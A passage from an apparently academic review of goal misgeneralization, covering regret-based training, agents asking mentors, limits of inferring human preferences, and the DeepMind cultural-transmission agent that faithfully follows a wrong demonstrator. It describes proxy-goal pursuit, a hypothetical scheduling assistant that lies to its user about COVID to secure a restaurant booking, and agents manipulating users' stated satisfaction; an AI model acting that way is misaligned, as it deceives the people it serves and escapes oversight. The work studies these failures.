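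Longer training helps up to a point. In the mazes with a dish, domain randomization at α = 0.1% gradually stopped failing after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

In an experiment similar to the CoinRun rerun, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the cheese leave the corner only within a small square around it, then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Regret-based methods sometimes generalized from the small square to the whole maze. Domain randomization did badly for every size of square, even when the square covered the entire grid, so the distinguishing mazes must have been too rare for their range to matter. In CoinRun the displaced coins were just as confined, but they appeared in most levels. The two experiments suggest that a narrow range of mistakes is less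 of a problem for engineers than rare mistakes, at least when they train with ordinary domain randomization.

### Owners that the simulator cannot produce

Regret-based training has an advantage for principals because nobody has to identify the proxy goal in advance. If an owner's error rate is one of fifty simulator settings, the algorithm can find that errors cause high regret and produce more of them, even if the engineers never suspected that the robot was merely following the arm.

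However, the algorithm can only search among settings the simulator can produce. If the code for every simulated owner aims the owner's arm at the wanted object's location, the pointing policy will have zero regret however the algorithm combines voices, delays and tremors. Theorem 2 still holds, because its guarantee covers only levels in the simulator, and none of those levels include people who point at the wrong drawer.

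In the main maze experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse's starting position but could not take the cheese out of the corner. ACCEL could therefore multiply a rare distinguishing maze but not create the first one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version whose edits moved the cheese to a random position. This version filled its store with distinguishing mazes and prevented the failure even at α = 0, where the original training mix contained none.

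For the household robot, the equivalent is an editing program that can turn the owner's arm away from what she wants. Whoever writes the program has to consider pointing errors as a possibility, but need not know that they are the one that matters. The theory also assumes that the reward in distinguishing levels reliably favours the true goal, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly such corner cases.

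They add that if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, other assumptions may be necessary. The remaining methods are meant to get the agent to recognize, after deployment, that training has not settled the goal.

### Keeping several goals in play

Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could represent all the functions that do well on the training data, instead of committing to one, and defer to people when those functions disagree. It might represent them with an ensemble of separately trained networks, or with a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. They did not test the proposal.

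If the owners in training had always pointed at what they wanted, the training data would fit both "go where the arm points" and "give the owner what she wants", so both hypotheses would remain on the list. When an owner then points at the fuse drawer and mentions her coffee, the robot should bring the fuse under the first hypothesis and the cup under the second, so it asks her.

This works only if the list includes the intended goal. Separately trained networks share their architecture and data, so if following the arm is simpler to learn, all of them may learn to follow it. They would then agree on the fuse. Random variation between networks could help. An ensemble of the maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained from different random seeds would have detected the conflict between colour and shape. But different seeds won't reliably produce the right alternative.

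A longer list can make the robot too cautious. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring unanimity may have this effect, while a weighted average depends heavily on the prior probabilities. Suppose that in 1,000 breakfasts, an owner wants a fuse once and points at the fuse drawer by mistake once. A robot that queries only this gesture asks two questions, one of them needless. If owners err at 1% of breakfasts and the robot queries every gesture, it asks 1,000 questions to catch ten mistakes, and its owner will probably soon turn it off.

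### Asking a mentor

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent can tell when to ask for help. They trained an agent on CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. At any step, the agent could let a mentor choose the next move. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins.

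Their first methods had the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its move, for instance when its most probable action had a low probability compared with training. With all five versions, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely. But it made most requests at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. It hardly ever asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was what had changed from training.

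Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, a separate network that learns what training observations look like and gives a high score to anything far from them. It barely improved on the first methods when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal representation of the image.

They then compared all of these with asking at random, handing over with a fixed probability at every step. At the same number of requests, random asking clearly beat the methods based on the agent's uncertainty and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests at least came early enough for the mentor to steer the agent to the coin. So asking helped, but requests timed by the agent's own signals did no better than random ones.

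To see what good timing would achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the new levels, which engineers could not do before deployment. The one that saw the raw image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent, and it far outperformed all the earlier methods. The one that saw only the original agent's internal representation asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

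The likely explanation is that the original agent did not represent the coin. Reaching the wall always brought the reward in training, so the network did not need to encode the coin separately. Likewise, if training on faultless owners has merged the wish and the gesture into one internal state, a robot can't detect when the two differ.

Trinh and colleagues measured the burden of asking only as the share of steps spent on it. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) subtracted a penalty from the reward for each step under an expert's control. At the highest penalty, an agent that lets the expert do everything earns roughly zero. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently the best, and all performed well below a near-optimal controller that had trained on the test conditions.

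In their set-up, the agent never meets the expert during training, so the designers need some way to predict which asking rule will work. Danesh and colleagues simulate the problem by training a deliberately weak agent on a few of the tasks and having the fully trained agent play the expert. This is a sensible way to simulate a lack of skill, but it is less suited to a wrong goal. The simulation takes place in the training environment, where the coin is still at the wall, so an agent that runs for the wall would still perform excellently as the expert.

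### Whether the change is visible

Some theoretical work gives guarantees for agents that ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes "local generalization", meaning that if a mentor has indicated that an action is safe in one state, the action is probably safe in similar states. Formally, transferring the mentor's advice from state s′ to state s changes its value by at most L‖s − s′‖, where L is a constant and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. The agent can then measure its distance from the nearest state where it has already asked, and ask again if that distance is large. According to the paper, avoiding catastrophe is impossible without this assumption, even under otherwise favourable conditions.

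Pointing errors fit the assumption poorly. An owner who points at the wrong drawer looks almost exactly like one who points at the right drawer, and the robot has seen the gesture thousands of times. The state is very close to a familiar one, but the right action is different. A measure of unfamiliarity would have to detect the odd combination of fuses and coffee, and if the owner points without speaking, there may be nothing to detect.

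Departures from other shared features are easier to detect. If every training owner stayed in the room, an empty room is a new kind of observation, and a detector might flag it as long as the network's representation retains who is present. An owner who changes her mind gives a second signal that conflicts with the first. A lie is harder to notice, because the liar usually tries to make it look like an ordinary request.

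Asking also requires someone whose answer is more reliable than the uncertain signal. The mentor in CoinRun had trained on the new levels and knew where to go. A household robot would usually ask its owner. If she pointed at the wrong drawer by accident, a spoken question will probably correct the mistake. But if she is wrong about what the drawer contains, she may confirm the error, and the robot will have used a question and become more confident in the wrong object.

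## Varying a feature requires knowing the principal's goal some other way

Engineers who notice that all their simulated owners point correctly can add some who don't. They can turn the arm towards the wrong drawer in one episode out of ten, change the owner's goal halfway through, or have her ask for something she doesn't want. They can vary presence with expert dropout, which hides the demonstrator for part of an episode. None of this is hard to program. In the earlier example, ten mistaken owners in 1,000 were enough to give policy I an advantage.

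This works in simulation because the program stores what each owner wants separately from where she points. When the two differ, the simulator still rewards the robot for bringing what she wants. A real owner supplies only the gesture, so engineers can't mark it as a mistake unless they learn what she wanted some other way. They might hope to learn it by watching her for longer and in more kitchens.

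### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that watching a person is not enough to infer what she wants if the observer doesn't know how rational she is. They model the person with two components. A reward function R scores every action in every situation and represents what she wants. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy and represents how she pursues what she wants, including her biases and blunders. The observer sees only her policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

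One owner values a cup at +1, a plate at 0 and a fuse at −1, and always points at the object on offer that they value most. A second owner has the opposite values and always points at the object they value least.

| Objects on offer | Values cups, picks the best | Values fuses, picks the worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cup, plate, fuse | Cup | Cup |
| Cup, fuse | Cup | Cup |
| Plate, fuse | Plate | Plate |

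The two owners point at the same object in every kitchen, but a helpful robot should bring the first one a cup and the second one a fuse. The same construction works for any person. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Given the reward −R, the planner −p therefore produces p(R), the original behaviour.

Any reward function can fit any behaviour. A planner that ignores its input and always outputs the policy π will produce π whether that input is a love of cups, a hatred of cups or complete indifference. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible.

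Watching the owner in more kitchens doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because an answer is another action, and a planner that gets everything backwards would also produce backwards answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more ordinary example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with four tens, and she calls even though he has been betting with great confidence. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but each explains her call when paired with a different way of judging Bob's hand. In practice, people could tell which goal she had by watching her play when she knew his cards,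 but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they would already have to assume a great deal about how humans act.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference could rule out the absurd pairs, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward yields the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a few extra symbols turn a program for the behaviour into a program for a pair that fits. One such pair is "she wants nothing and acts this way regardless". Another is "she gets a point for every action she takes", which, like policy P, leaves no room for mistakes. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few symbols, so the owner who wants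 fuses and always picks the worst is about as simple as the owner who wants cups.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number before naming a price sways people, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about complexity only as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A good account of someone's wishes and biases could be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that account plus a little more, so they would be slightly more complex. The sensible account and the reversed pair would still differ in length by only a few symbols, though, and the proof doesn't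 determine which is shorter.

Nobody believes in an owner who always picks what she likes least, because people assume that others mostly act to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and they conclude that an observer has to start with some of them, since behaviour alone can't supply them.

One such assumption is enough to dismiss the reversed owner, but it doesn't settle the milder cases that a household robot would meet. Suppose an owner points at the fuse drawer every morning because she wrongly believes it holds the cups. A robot that treats mistakes as independent accidents will soon be certain that she wants fuses, since ten accidents in a row at the same drawer are extremely unlikely. Common methods of goal inference treat people as "noisily rational", with random errors around the best choice, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that these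 methods go wrong when errors repeat in the same direction.

In meta-training, the training population replaces normative assumptions, because it supplies the robot's prior over goals paired with ways of pursuing them. So the theorem doesn't prevent a robot from learning intent inference, but it does mean that whoever builds the population must get these pairs from somewhere other than recorded behaviour.

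### What additional experts can settle

More observations help if the people being observed are competent. Shah and colleagues give an example in which an assistant learns from two of Alice's flight bookings. Alice strongly prefers non-stop flights, and she also prefers cheap flights and daytime flights. Both times she picked the only non-stop flight on offer, so her choices also fit someone who likes non-stop flights but prefers them expensive and at night. The assistant happens to learn those preferences instead and later books the worst flight available. A third booking that offered both a cheap daytime non-stop and an expensive overnight one would have corrected the mistake, as long as Alice picked the flight she preferred.

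Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such extra observations pin down the reward. They start from a known result about a single expert. If the expert takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the possible rewards are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

summed over next states s′. T gives the probability that the action leads to s′, γ is the discount on later rewards, and λ measures how much the expert values keeping its actions varied. The function v can assign any number to each state. For example, an owner who gains a point on entering the kitchen and loses a suitably adjusted amount on leaving it behaves exactly like an owner who gets neither. One expert therefore leaves as many free numbers as there are states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and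 IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasizes that this is a property of the model itself, so a better estimation method can't remove it.

Now suppose a second expert has the same reward but acts where actions have different effects, or discounts the future differently. Its behaviour gives a second expression for r, with its own free function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action. These equations have 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Adding a constant to every reward never changes what an expert does, so at least one unknown remains free. Rolland and colleagues proved that the two experts' behaviour determines the reward up to this constant if and only if the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1, leaving only one unknown free.

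One experiment used a grid with 100 cells and four moves, which gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. One expert slipped to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time, and the other 40%. This difference was enough for the matrix to reach the necessary rank of 199, and the experiment recovered the reward up to a constant.

In other environments, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment that contains a variable whose changes depend only on its own previous value, such as the weather. An expert who enjoys windy days can't make the wind blow, so the enjoyment never affects what the expert does. A robot can't change the wind either, so it doesn't need to know about this preference. On a grid with wind, they found that experts in four different wind conditions were enough to train an agent that acted optimally in new conditions,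 although the reward remained undetermined. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several rewards usually fit even unlimited data, but that an agent only needs one with the same optimal policies as the true reward.

All of this assumes that every expert acts optimally for the same reward. The rank condition involves only the environments and the discounts, so engineers can satisfy it without learning anything about the experts' competence. If all the experts avoided the left-hand corridor because they wrongly believed it was blocked, the method would recover a reward, up to a constant, that penalizes entering the corridor. Adding environments would make this answer more precise without correcting it. With 400 equations for 200 unknowns, some kinds of incompetence would be detectable because no reward could satisfy all the equations.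 But if a mistake looks like a preference in every environment, the equations still have a solution, and the mistake would go undetected.

Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow their idealized model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows what can happen when an assumption about the experts is wrong. In that paper, the experts share a reward but discount the future at different rates. If the observer assumes the wrong rates, the rewards that fit may not include the true one, even when a rank condition of this kind holds.

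Real observers also have limited data. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a two-state example where the rank condition holds but is almost useless. The expert's actions have no effect on what happens next in one environment, and only a slight effect in one state of the other. Both experts prefer the second state, but their behaviour looks nearly optimal for someone who wants to avoid it. An agent that learns this reversed goal does badly in an environment where actions matter more. Their alternative guarantee requires environments that differ by enough. This resembles the earlier finding that rare distinguishing cases may not correct a proxy goal.

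Their results also cover imperfect experts, with an extra error term that depends on how far the experts fall short. However, finding the size of that term for real people requires comparing their behaviour with their true reward, which is unknown.

### Two conditions for breaking a shared feature

To vary a feature that every training principal shares, engineers must meet two conditions. First, they must be able to include in training a principal who lacks the feature (the *inclusion* condition). Second, the reward for serving this principal must reflect what she really wants without relying on the missing feature (the *independent scoring* condition).

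Independent scoring is easy to overlook, and getting it wrong can be worse than leaving the principal out. Suppose an owner wants decaffeinated coffee and points at a jar of ordinary coffee that she believes is decaffeinated. One robot reads the labels and brings the decaffeinated jar, and she marks it down for disobeying her. Another brings the jar she pointed at, and she drinks the coffee and gives the robot full marks. She is the kind of mistaken owner that the training population lacked, yet her marks train the robot to bring whatever she points at.

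The size of this effect depends on how often the score repeats the mistake in the signal. As before, α is the share of distinguishing principals, and a robot scores 1 for the recorded object and 0 for any other. Let q be the share of distinguishing principals whose recorded goal is the object they wrongly pointed at, with the rest recorded correctly. Policy I then wins the point with a share 1 − q of them and policy P with a share q, so policy I's average advantage is

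α(1 − q) − αq = α(1 − 2q).

With α = 0.01, the advantage is 0.01 if the records are always right, zero if half of them repeat the mistake, and −0.01 if all of them do. When q is above one half, adding mistaken owners makes policy P more attractive.

Errors in the record do far less damage when they are unrelated to errors in the signal. Suppose there are four objects, and 30% of the time a clerk records one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random regardless of where the owner pointed. With a distinguishing principal, policy I scores 0.7 and policy P scores 0.1, so policy I keeps 60% of its advantage. Engineers can therefore use a noisy record of people's goals, as long as it doesn't go wrong whenever the signal does.

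Scripted owners can meet both conditions because the designer writes down the goal and the simulator uses it to calculate the reward. With real people, the record of the goal usually comes from what they say or choose, such as a rating or a preference between two results. The score then depends on how honest and consistent they are, and on whether they understand what they received.

The following table is an original analysis and does not come from any of the papers cited.

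| Feature to break | Scripted: inclusion | Scripted: independent scoring | People: inclusion | People: independent scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Yes: turn the arm to a wrong object | Yes: the goal is in the program | Yes, but mistakes may be rare | Only with a record that doesn't share the mistake, such as an assigned task |
| Presence | Yes: remove the owner for a while | Yes: the goal stays in the program | Yes: ask her to leave the room | Mostly: she can state the goal beforehand and check the result later |
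| Consistency | Yes: change the goal during the episode | Yes, once the designer decides which goal counts and when | Yes: people change their minds unprompted | Doubtful: her answers at different times disagree |
| Honesty | Yes: script a false request | Yes: the real goal is in the program | Partly: actors can lie on request, and real liars are hard to identify | Not from her own report: it needs outside evidence |

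Presence is the easiest feature to vary with real people. An owner who goes out for an hour still knows what she wanted when she comes back, so she can score what the robot did while she was away. The score relies on her remembering her goal and not having changed her mind, but not on her being in the room while the robot worked.

To vary a principal's competence, engineers can assign her goal. They tell a participant which object to obtain, let her direct the robot, and reward the robot for bringing that object regardless of what she says afterwards. The fruit-collecting game that Woodward and colleagues played with people works roughly like this, because the game determines which fruit earns points. The participants make real mistakes, but these don't affect the record of the goal. However, this method only covers mistakes in pursuing an assigned goal. It includes a participant who is told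 to fetch decaffeinated coffee and points at the wrong jar, but not someone who chooses coffee and later realizes she would have preferred tea.

That kind of discovery also complicates consistency. When an owner asks for coffee at eight o'clock and complains at nine that she wanted tea, she may have changed her mind, misspoken, or never had a settled preference. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that people's own accounts are unstable. Question order can change what people say about their values. In experiments by Slovic and Tversky (1974), some participants changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The evidence about irrelevant numbers and prices suggests that people's choices are no more reliable than their reports. To score such a person, engineers need a rule for which answer counts. A robot that trains on the result learns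 to satisfy that rule, for instance "serve what she says last", which may be wrong if she was tired when she last spoke.

Honesty is even harder to vary, because a principal who lies has a reason to keep the record consistent with the lie. An owner who asks for the television only to please a visitor will probably also give the robot a good rating while the visitor is watching. A private interview the next day would be better evidence, but it relies on her being honest in the interview. Engineers can hire actors and write down each actor's true goal. This restores the independent score, but the principals are then scripted and lie for reasons that someone else invented.

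The table leaves out a limitation of scripting, which is that scripted mistakes are only as realistic as the designer's idea of how people go wrong. Simulated users also differ from real ones in many other ways. Suppose that every scripted error sends the arm to a neighbouring drawer at random. The robot can then learn to allow for random slips and still assign zero probability to a principal having a lasting false belief about what a drawer contains. The training principals are no longer all competent, but they still share a narrower feature, since any of them who errs this time will probably point correctly next time.

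### Features that nobody listed

The two conditions help only with features that somebody has thought of. Shah and colleagues list some things that stay fixed while present-day systems train: there is no major world war, clean water is fairly cheap in developed countries, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. Nobody would put these in the specification of a household robot, and no such list is complete.

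Most fixed features are probably harmless. A fixed feature matters only if changing it can produce a distinguishing principal. For example, every training kitchen may be at sea level, but altitude has little to do with whether an owner points at what she wants. It is unclear how many fixed features are dangerous. Shah and colleagues suggest varying such features at test time and measuring what share lead to goal misgeneralization.

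Failures in image recognition give some reason for concern, since images are much simpler than a person's wishes. Shah and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to label an image malignant if it contained a ruler, and a pneumonia detector that gave higher predictions for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. In both cases the feature varied in the data, but it was correlated with the diagnosis. The developers would have had to suspect rulers and hospitals before they could separate them from disease.

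Engineers who don't know which features to suspect can still test every setting in their simulator. If there are 50 settings, each with a normal and an unusual value, switching every pair to its unusual values takes only 1,225 tests. But like regret-based training, this misses anything the simulator has no setting for.

Some of the missing settings may concern how the robot is scored rather than who owns it. Suppose all the real people who rate a robot do so within a minute of receiving the object. "Bring what pleases her at first sight" then earns the same reward as "bring what she wants", however varied the people are. The engineers could vary the delay if they thought of it, but simulating thousands of new owners would not solve the problem.

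Another unlisted feature is that the agent has little power over what its principal says. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and infer from the purchases that people like the products. A clumsy robot in training may never change anybody's mind, so "get the principal to say she is satisfied" and "satisfy the principal" reward the same actions until a more persuasive robot replaces it.

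Shah and colleagues continue their hypothetical with Alice asking her scheduling assistant for a video call because she doesn't want to get sick. The assistant, which is still pursuing restaurant bookings, falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she agrees to the restaurant. An engineer who scored the conversation by her final answer would record a success. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed systems to catch such failures early, but monitoring that relied on complaints would miss this one, because Alice believes the assistant and has nothing to report.

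## Experiments with scripted demonstrators: competence and presence

Engineers can easily break a shared feature with scripted demonstrators, because the simulator records the goal separately. Researchers at DeepMind came close to a controlled comparison of two shared features, presence and competence, when they trained an agent with a demonstrator that was sometimes absent but always right when present. The trained agent could carry on after the demonstrator had gone, but it also followed demonstrators that were wrong.

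In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues set out to train an agent that learns new behaviour by watching another player and reproduces it later in the same episode. They call this ability cultural transmission. A journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), describes the same agent and most of the same experiments.

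### Spheres in a hidden order

The agent moves around GoalCycle3D, a simulated landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and a few coloured spheres. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random cyclic order for the spheres. The first sphere the agent enters always earns +1. After that, it earns +1 for entering the next sphere in the order and −1 for entering a wrong one. After a mistake, it continues as if it had just entered its first sphere. Going round in the reverse direction earns the same rewards.

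The agent's sensors don't show the order. With n spheres, a random order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The agent can find the order by trial and error or by watching an *expert bot*, a scripted player whose program contains the order. The agent's inputs are distance readings, which pick up both the bot and the spheres, and the reward from its previous step.

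The bot has the same role as the owner's arm in the household example, though it is not quite a principal, since the agent doesn't serve it and earns reward only for its own visits to spheres. In both cases, a visible signal indicates a hidden goal, and the reward depends on the goal. Here the intended goal is to visit the spheres in the rewarded order, and a proxy goal is to go where the bot goes. The reward doesn't favour following the bot for its own sake.

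The agent also needed a memory, and during training it had to predict where the bot was relative to the agent's own position. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the penalty for bad predictions an attention loss. An agent trained without this loss treated the bot as background noise and scored zero. An agent without memory also scored zero. An agent that trained with no bot learned to avoid the spheres.

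The experiments also used expert dropout, which hid the bot for parts of an episode. At every step, the bot switched between visible and hidden with probability p. Training episodes lasted 1,800 steps and p ranged from 2/1,800 to 40/1,800, so the bot vanished or reappeared 2 to 40 times per episode on average.

The last component is automatic domain randomization, which adjusts the ranges of the random settings as the agent progresses. It controlled seven settings: the size of the world, two kinds of obstacle, two measures of bumpiness, the bot's speed and the dropout probability p. The spheres' positions and order also changed at random. No setting controlled whether the bot visited the spheres in the right order.

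### A score for relying on the bot

To measure how much an agent gains from the bot, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran it three times in each task: with the bot present throughout, with the bot present for the first half, and alone. If the agent's rewards are A_full, A_half and A_solo, and the bot's own reward is E, the transmission score is

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

Suppose the bot earns 20. An agent that can only follow earns 20 with the bot there throughout, 10 if it leaves halfway, and nothing alone. Its score is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers the route earns 20 in both conditions with the bot, so it scores 1. An agent that works out the order for itself does equally well in all three conditions and scores 0, however much reward it collects. The transmission score therefore measures how much the agent gains from the bot's help rather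 than how good the agent is.

This difference appeared in the simplest experiment, with four spheres in a small, flat and empty world whose size never changed. The agent first learned to move about. It then learned to follow the bot, and the transmission score rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route, and the score approached 1. Finally it became independent of the bot, trying out spheres and using the rewards to find the right order. It then went round faster than the bot, which passes through the centre of every sphere even though touching the edge is enough. The transmission score fell back towards 0 while the agent's reward continued to rise.

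This kind of network can therefore learn to check its own rewards and correct itself, at least in a small world, but it did not do so in the next experiment. Bhoopchand and colleagues started with the same small world and let automatic randomization gradually widen the range of world sizes. The agent learned to follow and remember as before, but it never became independent. Its transmission score stayed above 0.7 for the rest of training.

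The researchers wanted this outcome because they were studying learning from others. They explain that following the bot is worthwhile only while it has an information advantage. A larger world probably helps preserve that advantage because each wrong guess means a longer walk.

This result fits poorly with the claim that variety produces intent inference. Varying the worlds ruled out memorized routes, as intended, but it also made the agent rely more on its demonstrator, because the demonstrator's advice had become harder to test. The agent learned to trust the demonstrator, which was only one of the rules that still worked.

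### What the best agent could do

The best agent trained on games with five spheres, with all seven settings controlled automatically. Training took more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, or roughly 1.2 billion steps. The variety had to grow gradually. An agent that started with the hardest settings hardly learned anything, and one that trained on the whole range from the start reached only half the transmission score.

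The agent reached a transmission score of 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres, where the demonstrator was a recording of a person. It had never trained with four spheres, in worlds that large or with a human demonstrator. After the demonstrator left, it continued to do well for several periods of 900 steps, although each training episode had lasted only 1,800 steps. Variety in training clearly produced the generalization its advocates expect, since a rule tied to particular worlds or to the bot's style of movement would have failed.

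However, the human demonstrator was a member of the research team who knew the right order and took a nearly optimal path. Replacing the bot with a person therefore changed how the demonstrator moved, but not how reliable it was. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that results from one player on their own team can't support claims about people in general.

They also tested whether the agent was using the demonstrator's information or just performing better because a demonstrator was present. Each order gives the same reward in both directions, so they had the bot demonstrate one direction in one episode and the opposite direction in another. Over 1,000 trials, the agent followed the demonstrated direction in every cycle it completed.

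This is strong evidence that the agent gets the order from the bot, but it doesn't show whether the agent would still do so if the bot were wrong. An agent would match the bot's direction every time if it copied the bot, or if it inferred the rewarded order and had good reason to think the bot was right.

### A demonstrator that is always wrong

Bhoopchand and colleagues then had the bot demonstrate a wrong order for the first half of an episode and disappear. The agent followed the bot and, once alone, repeated the wrong route. In another episode, which appears in the 2022 version, the bot took a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one. The agent still followed it, although it had just spent 900 steps collecting rewards on the correct route and, in other tests, could remember such a route long after the bot had gone.

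These are plots of single episodes, but Shah and colleagues tested the same agent more systematically. They paired it with several new partners, including an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order, and kept the partner visible throughout. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far below a policy that acts at random.

A small calculation shows why faithful copying scores so badly. Suppose the rewarded order of five spheres is A, B, C, D, E, and the anti-expert visits A, C, E, B, D. No two spheres it visits in a row are adjacent in the rewarded order, in either direction, so every sphere after the first is wrong. A follower earns 1 − 4 = −3 on the first lap and −5 on each later lap, while an agent that did nothing would finish with 0.

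The agent had the information it needed to notice. Its previous reward was one of its inputs, and in this game a penalty is excellent evidence that something is wrong. Say that 1% of bots in training had been anti-experts, and that an agent following a correct bot blunders into a wrong sphere on 5% of its moves. Each penalty then makes an anti-expert 20 times more likely relative to a correct bot:

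| Penalties in a row | Odds that the bot is an anti-expert |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 99 |
| 1 | About 1 to 5 |
| 2 | About 4 to 1 |
| 3 | About 80 to 1 |

An ideal learner with this training would abandon the anti-expert during the first lap, though the percentages are invented and the calculation treats blunders as independent. If no bot in training was ever wrong, the learner's odds that a bot is unreliable start at zero and remain zero whatever the bot does.

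Activity inside the network fits this picture. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the agent's memory that became active when the agent entered a sphere, apparently in anticipation of reward. When the agent was alone, the penalty for entering a wrong sphere weakened this response, so the network does react to negative rewards. The penalty did not have this effect when the bot, which had always been right, was present. This evidence comes from a single unit in a few example episodes, and it fits a fixed false belief about the bot as well as it fits a goal of following the bot.

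Unlike the agent from the small, fixed world, this agent had never learned to find the order by experiment, and it could not solve the task without a bot. This makes its failure less surprising and leaves some doubt about whether it had the capability that the definition of goal misgeneralization requires. But its inability to solve the task alone doesn't explain the size of the loss. It could have limited the damage to −2 by stopping after the third penalty, which requires no skill. Nor does that inability explain why the agent abandoned a correct route it had just been following.

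Shah and colleagues also show a plain loss of ability, which they caused by turning the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it still competently avoided obstacles and reached one sphere after another, but in the wrong order.

### What each kind of variation could teach

The training settings explain this combination of strengths and weaknesses. Each one made certain habits unprofitable, but only dropout ever made it unprofitable to follow the bot and do nothing else:

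| What varied | Habit that stopped paying | Did following the bot still pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions of spheres and obstacles | Taking a memorized route | Yes |
| Rewarded order | Visiting colours in a fixed order | Yes |
| Bot's speed | Moving at one particular pace | Yes |
| Bot's presence | Following without remembering | Not while the bot was hidden |
| Correctness of the bot's order | None, because it never varied | Yes, whenever the bot was visible |

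Dropout worked because the difference in reward was both large and common. If the bot leaves halfway through an episode, an agent that can only follow loses half of the available reward. Even at the lowest dropout probability, the bot would vanish or reappear in about six of every seven episodes. In the earlier notation, α and L were both high for dropout, whereas α was zero for the correctness of the bot's order.

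A comparison agent trained without dropout collected more reward early in training, because it always had a bot to follow, but it could not continue once the bot had left. Agents trained with dropout learned to continue by extending the old habit from "go where the bot goes" to "go where the bot goes, and when it is out of sight, go where it went". The longer rule is enough to earn full reward in training, and it explains why the agent repeated a wrong route after the bot had disappeared.

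How engineers vary a feature also affects what the agent learns. In Borsa and colleagues (2017), as summarized in the supplement to the journal version, agents learned to find and follow an expert through a maze. When the researchers phased the expert out over training, the agents learned to solve the maze without it. Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the bot within episodes, after it had shown part of the route, which rewarded agents for remembering what they had seen. Both methods vary the demonstrator's presence, but only phasing it out gives the agent a reason to do without demonstrations altogether.

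Varying a feature is no use if the agent doesn't notice it. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the agent's memory whether the bot was present. In the agents trained with both dropout and the attention loss, a few units carried almost all of this information. The agent trained with dropout but no attention loss had experienced the same absences but hadn't learned to use the bot. The classifier did poorly on that agent's memory, and no such units were found.

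The best agent also learned only a limited lesson about presence from dropout. In training, either a reliable bot was in view or no bot was, so the agent never had to choose between what it remembered and what a visible bot was doing. That conflict first arose when the bot switched to a wrong route halfway through an episode, and the agent followed the bot rather than its memory.

A household robot with the same training would remember the owner's wishes after the owner left the house empty. But if a guest then came in and started opening drawers, nothing in the robot's training would have taught it to prefer the owner's earlier instructions to the guest's goal. To teach this, engineers would need episodes in which the demonstrator leaves and someone with a different goal arrives, while the reward still depends on the demonstrator's goal.

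### Clumsy demonstrators are still right

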